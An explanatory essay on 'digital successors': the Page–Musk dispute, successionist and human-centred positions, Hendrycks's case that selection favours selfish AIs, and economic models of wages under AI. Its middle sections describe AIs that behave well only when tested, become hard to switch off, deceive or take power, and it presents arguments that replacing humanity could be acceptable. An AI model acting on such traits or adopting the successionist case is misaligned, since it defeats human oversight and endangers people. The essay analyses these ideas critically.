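# Digital successors, competition with humanity, and the case for human-centred futures

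## Who wants AI to succeed humanity, who does not, and what they disagree about

A digital successor is an AI, or a population of AIs, that replaces humanity as the main shaper of the future. Some researchers and entrepreneurs expect advanced AI to become one. A smaller number hold a view called successionism, which says that replacing humanity with worthy AI would be good, or at least acceptable. Their opponents want a human-centred future, in which humans survive and keep the final say over civilisation's direction. The debate is older than the computer, and its best-known episode is a private quarrel between two technology founders.

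Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, argued about AI at a party in California's Napa Valley in 2015. Page called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who gives a being more or less moral weight only because of its species. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled the conversation in his book *Life 3.0*. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Tegmark remembers Page describing digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also worried that "AI paranoia" might delay a digital utopia or lead to a military takeover of AI, according to The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI digital god*, which draws on the same book.

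Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson tells a similar story in *The control key* (2023), but sets it before the end of 2013, so the two men may have had the argument more than once. In his version, Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thinks this is sentimental and asks why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable, and Musk answers, "I am pro-human."

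Musk gave the harshest version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company he co-founded. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk had a reason to tell it that way, since his case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charitable counterweight to Google. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) note in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that CNN asked Google for comment, and none of these accounts comes from Page himself. There is fairly good evidence that Page saw digital minds as a welcome next step, but the claim that he was content with human extinction rests on Musk's word.

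Musk's position has become less clear. On 3 August 2014 (the date given in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*), he tweeted his hope that humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, and added that this was, unfortunately, looking more and more probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and then has nothing left to do. Alvy (2015) gives the whole tweet in Spanish in *Superinteligencias futuras*. On 5 October 2026 Musk used the same image approvingly, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

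Many readers took Musk's post as a conversion to successionism. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's futurism, collects reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), including cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's comment that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Mother Jones also read the post as successionism in *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) and asked Musk's AI company, xAI, whether that was company policy; xAI did not immediately respond. But the post is one sentence long and does not state that humans should disappear once they have served as AI's bootloader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that Musk continued to warn about AI safety.

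Eight weeks later, Musk gave an interview to the podcast *God Coded*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* dates the interview to 1 December 2026. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), he retold the story of his quarrel with Page and gave it as his reason for creating OpenAI. The Romanian outlet Gândul reports that he also said he wants a future in which humanity and AI both thrive.

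A February 2026 interview with Musk had already split its audience in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk would be satisfied as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent, while The News International's *Elon Musk declares himself ‘pro-human’ in recent podcast on AI and future* presented the interview as a defence of humanity. Recording what Musk has said, with dates, is safer than assigning him to a camp.

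### Three questions that people run together

The disagreement over AI succession involves three questions. The first is whether advanced AI would outcompete humans for resources and influence. This is a forecast, and evidence from biology, economics and experiment bears on it. The second is whether it would be good if AI took humanity's place, which is a moral judgement that no forecast can settle. The third is which outcomes would become permanent. This affects how much the other two questions matter, because later generations can repair some mistakes and not others.

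Musk tweeted in 2014 that it was increasingly probable that humans were only preparing the way for machines, and that he hoped they were not. He came close to predicting that AI would succeed humanity, but he did not want it to. Page, by contrast, seems to have both expected and wanted it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that he expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources one day and that "the best would win".

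*Why I am not a successionist* rates the risk of extinction from AI as low but still rejects succession, even by an AI that would produce more total value than our own descendants. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander says he could accept AI successors that were conscious, existed as distinct individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy, provided they did not replace humans by force. He does not think such AIs will appear by default, which gives him a reason for caution that does not depend on loyalty to the human species.

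People on every side worry about irreversible outcomes. Extinction is the clearest example, and a transfer of power to AI might also be permanent. But Alexander has the same worry about refusing to build such systems. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, Alexander argues that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

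### From Samuel Butler to the New York symposium

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that humans were building their own successors. In time, humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. At least half in satire, he called for a war to the death against every machine.

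Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, took up the same idea in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He supposed that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human powers. They would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing cited Butler when he made this forecast, but did not discuss whether the outcome would be good or bad.

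The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the idea of AI succeeding humanity. His book *Mind Children* (1988) described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit its culture but not its genes, and treated their eventual independence much as a parent might treat a child's. The book also imagined a surgical procedure that would move a living person's mind, layer by layer, from brain to computer. It therefore helped start two traditions, AI succession and mind uploading, that later writers often confuse.

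In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that a dispute over whether to build godlike machines would lead to a war that would kill billions. On one side would be "Cosmists", who want to build the machines and regard doing so as humanity's destiny, and on the other "Terrans", who would fight to prevent it. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but openly worried about what might be lost if they won.

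Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026) describes an invite-only symposium held in New York in 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, spoke against the idea at the event: "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us."

### What makes a digital mind different

People take succession seriously partly because, as Turing remarked, the machines would not die. A digital mind here means a computation that someone can store as a file and run on a chip. It therefore differs from a biological mind in four ways, whether or not it is conscious.

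The most important difference is that a trained AI can be copied. A human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and that training is lost when the person dies. A developer can copy a trained AI as fast as a computer can transfer the file, and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Every copy starts with everything the original had learned, including its mistakes.

A digital mind can also run faster on better or more plentiful hardware. Neurons fire at most several hundred times a second, while chips run billions of cycles. This ratio overstates the advantage, because imitating one neuron takes many cycles, but even a modest speed-up would matter. A mind running a hundred times faster than a human would do a year of human thinking in under four days.

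The third difference is that a programmer can edit a digital mind directly, test the change on a copy and restore the saved version if it fails. Nobody can do this with a brain. This access also makes a digital mind vulnerable, because whoever controls the file could make it want what they want, or delete it.

Finally, a digital mind stored as a file does not age. The chips it runs on wear out, but it can move to new ones. It still depends on electricity, factories, and people or robots to do the maintenance, so "immortal" is too strong a word.

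Today's AI systems already have these properties. Human minds would gain them only through uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, which nobody has achieved. The Nation points out that uploaded people could share memories and personality traits, and infers that everyone would merge into one hive mind. Sharing would make that possible but wouldn't force anyone to do it. The question is open for AIs too. Astral Codex Ten notes that millions of instances of one language model already run side by side, and doubts that anyone can tell whether a society of them would resemble a nation or a single creature.

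### Five positions

People who argue about succession usually have one of five futures in mind. These differ in what happens to biological humans and in who is in control.

| Position | Biological humans | Who steers civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | May die out; their survival is not the aim | New AIs |
| Transformation | Some or all become digital beings | Former humans in digital form, perhaps with AIs |
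| Coexistence | Survive | Humans and AIs, neither ruling the other |
| Handover | Survive | AIs, because humans chose to give them the role |
| Continued human control | Survive | Humans, with AI as a tool |

Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella are the usual examples of the replacement view. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by trial, error and reward), argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that the change is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, focuses on the quality of the successor. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly leave the future to it, so by his standard replacement by an unworthy AI would be a disaster. It is uncertain how many people agree with them. Futurism repeats remarks by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier,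 whose impression as an insider is that believers are few but hold very influential positions.

Moravec's uploading procedure belongs to the transformation view, whose most famous advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines. The Nation quotes him warning that anyone who declines the upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that humanity could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out what a successful merger looks like. He has since posted that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

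Merging with AI may be a poor way for people to keep up with it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but today the human adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking follow the same pattern, a merged mind would be slower than a purely artificial one by the time the surgery to create it existed. Chess alone cannot show that they will, but it is evidence against assuming that people can avoid replacement simply by merging with AI.

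Handing power to AI is easy to mistake for human control, because humans make the decision. In the scenario *AI 2040*, for example, "Plan A" ends with people willingly passing all power to trustworthy AIs, according to Torres's hostile summary. Some critics call this disempowerment, the loss of humans' ability to steer their collective future, and the term is accurate if the decision cannot be reversed. Alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals that people intend, is compatible with both handover and human control, because people could use an AI with excellent values as a tool or give it all power.

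Carson's plea for AI as a tool is the simplest version of continued human control. Coexistence differs in giving AIs a standing of their own. Musk's December wish that humanity and AI both thrive comes closest to coexistence, but it leaves open who would decide when the two disagree.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the label covers only those who want newly built AIs to displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island". It leaves out people who reject that plan and want to become digital beings themselves. Torres says both groups expect a new kind of being to replace our biological species, and calls both "pro-extinctionist". Some people want the new beings to live alongside ordinary humans, but Torres finds this implausible because humans would be useless to their superiors and would use up resources that those superiors could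 put to other purposes.

The complaint about the word "successionist" is fair, because a reader who hears only of successionists could miss that many of their opponents also want biological humans to be replaced. But "pro-extinctionist" is confusing too. Torres applies the charge to Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, while granting that he would probably never say in public that the species should die out. In the passages Torres quotes, Amodei discusses longer lives and uploads that might someday help people overcome their physical limits. Calling that a wish for extinction assumes that enhanced or digital beings would crowd out everyone else, which is a prediction about competition rather than a description of what Amodei wants.

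## Evolutionary theory: whether selection would favour AI over humans

The prediction that digital minds would crowd out biological ones usually rests on Darwin's theory of natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the fullest case for it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will be selfish. It would not be enough for some developers to build AIs that care about people, because AIs from less careful developers would spread faster.

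Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a biologist's sense. An organism or program is selfish if it spreads its own information, such as its genes or code, at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers readier to mate, and genes for this behaviour spread without any lion intending it. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly too. This definition is so broad that it is easy to show that selection will favour selfish AIs, but some of them might do nothing worse than replace workers, as tractors did. Hendrycks needs further arguments to show that selection will favour AIs that deceive people or take power from them.

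### The conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which acquired features such as tabs and pop-up blockers as their makers competed for users. Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer in 2022 and now promotes Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread even to a rival's product.

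AIs easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies and armies want different AIs for different jobs, so there will probably be many kinds. Developers build each new model from the code, data and methods of older ones, so it resembles them. Customers adopt some models far more widely than others.

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how fast a trait spreads under these conditions. In its simplest form it reads:

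change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI agents bend rules and leave 1.2 copies for every copy the others leave. After one generation 54.5% of agents bend rules, and after ten generations 86% do. Human generations take decades, but developers can replace AI models within months, and AIs that redesigned themselves might produce a new generation in minutes.

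The full equation has a second term, for changes that occur during copying. This term matters for AI because a developer who notices that a model lies can train the habit out of its successor. If developers do this well enough, they can cancel the effect of selection.

Lewontin's conditions are also easy to meet. Hendrycks lists musical genres, car designs and legal systems among the things that meet them, and none of these threatens to replace people. He answers that such things are not agents, or cannot exist without people, or do not compete with people very hard. He also accepts that once the conditions hold, the open question is how intense selection will be. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, come in many varieties and operate amid fierce economic or military rivalry.

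### Why competition might reward selfish AIs

Suppose two companies give AI agents the same task, but one tells its agent never to break the law and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so Hendrycks expects it to do better on the whole. Staff at both companies check the agents' work at first. After months without a serious error, the checks look like a waste of money, and a company that keeps them falls behind one that drops them.

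Governments at war face a harsher version of this choice. Hendrycks imagines leaders who believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that holding back means certain defeat. These leaders might rationally take the risk, and so might their enemies.

Selection could also produce something like a survival instinct in AIs that have no wish to survive. If a company can easily switch off one AI but has built another into its payroll, ordering and customer service, the second is more likely to be running in five years. If this happens at thousands of companies, the AIs that remain will tend to be hard to switch off, even though nobody designed them that way.

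Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker than his thought experiments. Programmers could inspect the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a system learns its own methods from data or practice, and accepted that they could no longer follow its reasoning because it performed so much better. Competition did lead them to give up a useful safety property. But a system can be hard to understand without being selfish, and the example does not show competition producing AIs that work against their owners.

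Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the same causes would make AIs kind to humans. He thinks that most of them would make AIs kind to one another instead:

- Animals often help those who can return the favour. Vampire bats share blood with neighbours that have failed to feed. But humans might have little to offer a far more capable AI, much as ravens have little to offer us.
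- Animals help relatives who share their genes. Hamilton's rule says that such help spreads when relatedness multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost. (Hendrycks words the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion survives the slip.) Humans and AIs share almost nothing in this sense.
- Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't. Once humans add nothing to a group, though, a group made up only of AIs would beat a mixed one.

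Some people hope that more intelligent AIs would be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this hope depends on whether reasoning can discover moral truths, whether those truths turn out well for humans, and whether AIs choose to act on them. An AI that wanted to maximise happiness might conclude that digital minds would make better use of the planet than humans would.

This is the strongest part of his paper because it shows that examples of cooperation in nature do not answer his worry. But the point about reciprocity depends on humans having nothing left to trade, which is an economic question.

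### A smaller share, or no humans at all

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A population may lose its resources to a rival and die out, or it may survive, perhaps without shrinking, while its share of the total population and wealth keeps falling. Two simple models with invented numbers illustrate the difference.

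Suppose AIs make up 1% of a combined population of AIs and humans, so that there is one AI for every 99 people, and the ratio of AIs to humans grows by 10% a year. AIs reach half the population when the ratio reaches one, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48 years. If the ratio grows by 50% a year, it takes about 11 years. In both cases, this can happen without the number of humans falling. If the human population grew by 1% a year throughout the 48 years, there would be about 60% more people at the end, but their share of the population would still have fallen from 99% to half.

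The second illustration uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, with which ecologists describe two species that compete for resources. Let H be the number of humans and A the number of AIs, both in billions:

dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aA)/10)

dA/dt = sA(1 − (A + bH)/100)

The left-hand sides give how fast each population changes, and r and s are the growth rates when resources are plentiful. On their own, humans would level off at 10 billion and AIs at 100 billion, limits that ecologists call carrying capacities. a measures how much of what humans need one AI uses up, compared with one extra human. b likewise measures the effect of a human on AIs, and is always 1 here.

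If a is 0.2, then 100 billion AIs use up as much of what humans need as 20 billion people would. There is only enough for 10 billion people, so the human population falls to zero. If a is 0.05, 100 billion AIs use up only as much as 5 billion people would. The two populations then settle where H + 0.05A = 10 and A + H = 100, which gives about 5.3 billion humans and 94.7 billion AIs.

With these carrying capacities, humans survive only if a is below 10/100, or 0.1. The growth rates r and s do not appear in that condition, so how fast AIs copy themselves affects only how soon humans decline. Whether humans die out depends on how much the two populations need the same things and how many AIs there is room for. If the carrying capacity for AIs doubled to 200 billion, even an a of 0.05 would drive humans to extinction.

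Nobody has measured a. Computers do not eat, which suggests that a is small, but power stations and data centres take up land, water and metal that people also use. The equations also leave out trade, property and law, and they assume that every AI leaves humans with less. Bostrom points out that productive machines might increase total resources so much that people end up with more, even as their share falls. We can therefore infer very little about whether humans will survive from a forecast that AIs will outnumber them.

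### Who does the selecting

Hendrycks's paper contains no model of how strong any of these pressures would be. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen says that biology and economics are full of suitable models, and asks why Hendrycks, who he says puts the probability of doom above 80%, has not built one. Cowen wants such a model to include the fact that people recommend and reproduce the AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wants it to include contracts. Economists have long studied how to reward self-interested workers so that they still do most of what their employer wants, and people could stop investing in AIs that shirked altogether.

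The complaint about the missing model is fair. The Price equation gives the result if rule-bending AIs leave more copies, but it cannot show that they will. On the point about pleasing people, Hendrycks argues that an AI can please its users by flattering them or by seeming more useful than it is. This shows that consumer choice is an imperfect filter, but not how imperfect it is.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the comparison with animals. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, quotes him as arguing that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun says that "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and that people can give an intelligent machine whatever goals they choose. He is right that intelligence alone need not bring a drive to survive. But Hendrycks claims that companies and armies are already subjecting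 AI systems to selection, and LeCun cannot rebut that claim by pointing to how AI began.

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who wrote a peer-reviewed reply to Hendrycks with Simon Friederich, does answer it. He agrees that AIs satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but says that dogs do too, and that breeders made dogs gentle by not breeding the ones that bit. He thinks only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. When humans control an animal's reproduction, they domesticate it, and it develops the traits they want. Boudry argues that AIs are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to build and release, and most of those people want friendly, cooperative ones.

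Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He replies that the breeders are under pressure too. When a company picks the most competitive AI because it would otherwise go bankrupt, market pressure largely determines its choice. If a company bred its AIs for honesty and they performed somewhat worse as a result, it might lose to a rival that didn't breed for honesty.

Breeders can also select only for what they can see. Darwin makes this point in a passage that Boudry himself quotes, contrasting breeders, who work on visible traits, with nature, which acts on "the whole machinery of life". Breeders can see that a dog bites, but developers can't see bad behaviour in an AI that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Hendrycks compares this to the Volkswagen cars whose software cut their emissions only during official tests, so that regulators trying to select for clean cars approved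 polluting ones. This is a serious problem for the analogy with dogs, and how serious depends on how well developers can look inside their systems.

Boudry and Hendrycks both use aviation as evidence. Boudry says flying became safer despite fierce competition because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Hendrycks credits the US aviation regulator, which must approve aircraft before they fly, and notes that its rules are "written in blood", meaning that each followed an accident. The history fits both accounts, so it cannot show that the market alone would make AI safe. Air crashes are also public, and the industry survives them, so there is time to learn from them.

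On military competition, Boudry argues that no government wants a weapon that might turn on its makers. That is surely true, but the generals Hendrycks describes do not want one either, and accept the risk because they fear losing.

Boudry concedes that superintelligent AIs would become dangerous if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survived and reproduced. The two sides disagree about how far AI development is from that environment. Boudry's test is who controls reproduction, and it is a good one. He wrote in early 2025 that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. His comparison with dog breeding becomes weaker as developers hand AI more of the work of designing, testing and releasing new models.

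### What it would take to steer evolution

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable, and he proposes several defences. Developers could train an AI to weigh several moral theories through a simulated parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and build tools that inspect an AI's inner workings for signs of deception. AIs with different goals could also cooperate to stop any one of them from seizing control, which Hendrycks calls an AI Leviathan. The arrangement would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs cooperated against humans.

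He therefore wants humans to remain part of the Leviathan, in a partnership like the one between corals and the algae inside them. The coral shelters the algae, which give it up to 90% of the organic material they make. Some such partnerships last so long that biologists study the partners as a unit. But the algae gain from living in the coral, whereas humans might only slow advanced AIs down. People could design AIs to depend on human wellbeing, but selection would then favour any AI that found a way around this.

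Hendrycks therefore mainly recommends reducing competition itself, through cooperation between companies and governments on an unprecedented scale. He also advises against granting AIs rights for the next several decades, because people could then no longer freely decide which AIs to keep.

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier by imagining what competition might do to minds that humans would be happy to have as descendants. In one of his scenarios, uploaded people start to rent modules to do their thinking, first for arithmetic, then for writing, then for managing their lives. These more efficient minds gradually outcompete those who insist on thinking for themselves. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only a technologically brilliant and wealthy economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In his other scenario, the minds remain conscious but do nothing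 except monotonous work, because friendship, art and play no longer help anyone to compete.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a form of display, like a peacock's tail, which shows that the bird is fit enough to survive despite the burden. Many displays evolved to attract mates, which digital minds may not need. These minds might also hire an auditor to certify their abilities instead of displaying them.

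Bostrom says it would not matter if machines replaced biological humans, provided the machines were conscious and their lives went well. His argument is therefore as much of a problem for people who welcome AI successors as for people who oppose them. Hendrycks adds that unrestrained evolution could lock AIs into endless arms races with one another, which would be bad for the AIs too. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, which is not necessarily the best kind of intelligence, though Larry Page may have expected that kind to win. Bostrom notes that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, but the result would not be good.

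Bostrom argues that banning dangerous kinds of mind would not be enough, because learning and experiment would keep producing new ones. Society would have to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that live worthwhile lives. A single country could not do this for long, because countries without the tax would grow faster and selection would resume between countries. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level that has no outside competitors and can prevent threats to its own rule. It could be a world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

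The conclusion depends on strong assumptions: living well must reduce competitiveness enough to matter, and fast-growing rivals must be able to take what others already own, or at least everything that nobody owns yet. Bostrom does not claim to know that the bad scenarios are the default. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and in *What is a singleton?* (2006) he writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. How permanent a singleton's values would be is a question about lock-in rather than evolution.

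### Selection among space colonists

Bostrom's worry about unowned resources comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The paper is a formal model of the kind Cowen asked for, although it is about interstellar colonists and applies to any species. In the model, colonists land at a star, grow, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Hanson assumes that colonies differ in their values and act independently, that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, and that the process has run for a very long time.

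If a colony launches N seeds and on average one in A survives the journey, the colony founds N/A new colonies on average. Hanson shows that at the leading edge of the expansion this number must fall to one. If it were two, some colonists could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and still found more than one colony each. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. This continues until no growth is left to trade for speed. The colonists at the front come to value whatever keeps them there, and Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

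Nobody in the model needs to want this outcome. Hanson writes in *The Great Filter* that others come to outnumber those who "travel too slow, linger too long, or choose not to replicate". In a 2003 mailing-list post, Hanson concluded, as Bostrom did, that nobody takes over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

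How much would be lost depends on how large an advantage the pure expanders have. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts want only to expand. If the Eudaimonians had to build happy societies at every stop, the Locusts would claim most of the territory. But the Eudaimonians could also claim territory first and build later, in which case caring about happiness might slow them very little.

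That strategy works only if their descendants still want happy societies when the time comes, and in Hanson's model selection has many generations to change what colonists want. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that there are so many generations because Hanson assumes short hops between stars. A civilisation that sent probes directly to distant targets would need far fewer generations, so its founders' values would be more likely to survive.

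## Economic theory: whether humans could still earn or own enough to live

Hendrycks doubts that AIs would cooperate with humans for mutual benefit, because he expects humans to have little to offer a far more capable partner. David Ricardo gave economists an answer to this kind of worry in 1817, when he showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. His result is correct, but it guarantees less than many people think.

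### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, explains Ricardo's result with hot dogs in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The country of Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Sylvania is slower at making both, but it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs because it gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes.

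Now suppose a Sylvanian needs those 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to stay alive, but can work only 40 hours. She starves with or without trade. Ricardo's result shows that trading is better than not trading, but it doesn't show that either provides enough to live on. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while earning a fraction of today's wages.

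Suppose an AI can do an hour of a person's work for $20. Nobody will pay a human more than that for the same work, so the AI's price caps the human's wage. If the price falls fivefold every year, the cap is $4 an hour after one year and $0.80 after two. A person who needs to earn $2 an hour to pay for food and shelter could still live on the wage after one year, but the cap would fall below $2 during the second.

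The example assumes that AIs are perfect substitutes for people, so customers do not care who does the work, and that anyone can hire as many AIs as they like at the going price. It also assumes that the cost of living stays the same while the cost of labour collapses. If AIs farmed and built houses for $0.80 an hour, food and housing would get cheaper too, unless the land or energy they require became more expensive.

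The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, rejects the assumption of unlimited supply because AI needs computing power, or "compute", which will always be limited. Suppose a given amount of compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. It would still make sense to leave the appointment to the human and use the compute for engineering. Smith adds that more compute wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it.

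Scarcity keeps the price of AI above zero, but not necessarily above what a person needs to live. Suppose compute is so abundant that the amount needed to treat one patient would be worth only $900 in its next-best use, and so rents for $900. A patient who hires the AI gets $1,000 of medicine for $900 and is $100 better off. To compete, a human doctor whose appointment is worth $200 to the patient can charge at most $100. If the compute rents for $810, she can charge at most $10. In both cases she may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, because she may be even worse than the AI at engineering.

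When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had argued only that well-paid human work was possible. His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as compute. Energy is not such a limit, because people need it too. If turning energy into more compute were easy, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith compares this to the cultivation of cash crops in India in the late 1800s, which many people think worsened a famine that killed millions. He doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, because chip factories are hard to build and their cost doubles about every four years. But he now favours laws to stop data centres taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

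### Workers that employers can copy

*The Struggle with Inequality* (2021) outlines a classical theory, associated with Adam Smith and Thomas Malthus, of why wages might stay at subsistence. In this theory, when wages rise, the population grows, and the extra workers compete wages back down. Marx rejected this law of population. He thought that labour-saving machines held wages down by putting people out of work.

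Robin Hanson's models of AI combine the two mechanisms, because his machines are workers that multiply. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, he imagined that uploading had become possible. An employer would pay for another copy of an uploaded worker whenever the copy could earn more than it cost to make and run. Copies would therefore multiply, much faster than Malthus's workers, until the wage fell to that cost. This is a copy's subsistence level, and it could be far below that of a person, who needs food and housing.

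A standard textbook formula shows how far copying workers could lower wages. Let output be K^(1/3) × N^(2/3), where K is the amount of capital, such as buildings and equipment, and N is the number of workers, human or copied. If K is fixed, the wage is inversely proportional to the cube root of N. If the wage starts at $20 an hour and a copy costs $0.80 an hour to run, N grows 15,625-fold before adding copies stops being profitable. By then the wage has fallen to $0.80, a twenty-fifth of its starting level, while output and the income from each unit of capital have both grown 625-fold. The wage would then be too low to live on, though someone who owned even a little capital might be rich.

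*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) describes how computers could first raise wages and then lower them. At first, computers do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, and they make people in other jobs more productive, so wages rise. As computers take over most jobs, replacement can outweigh this benefit, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. Output meanwhile grows much faster than before, so human labour's share of income shrinks towards nothing. Decades of rising wages are therefore not good evidence that wages will keep rising.

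His book *The Age of Em* (2016) pictures a society of such copies, or "ems", whose economy doubles in size every month or so. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living and are in effect retired, living on investments made before the change. The conclusions of all three works depend on free competition and no limit on the number of copies. A government could set such a limit, but it would then face the problem Bostrom describes, because rivals without a limit would grow faster.

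### When computers can do all work

In *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz study technology that replaces workers, without assuming that it copies human minds. A machine that can do a worker's job caps the wage at the machine's cost. As machines multiply, labour's share of income shrinks, and the gains go to innovators and to the owners of whatever has become more valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that everyone would gain from new technology if everyone were perfectly insured against it, because there would be more to share.

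Nobody sells such insurance, so governments would have to tax the winners. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, find that under plausible conditions governments could compensate the losers without distorting the economy, even if machines came to dominate human labour. A land tax is the textbook example of a non-distorting tax, since landowners can't respond by producing less land. Nothing in the model ensures that governments would compensate the losers. The paper ends with the possibility that superhuman AI would push humanity into a "Malthusian destiny".

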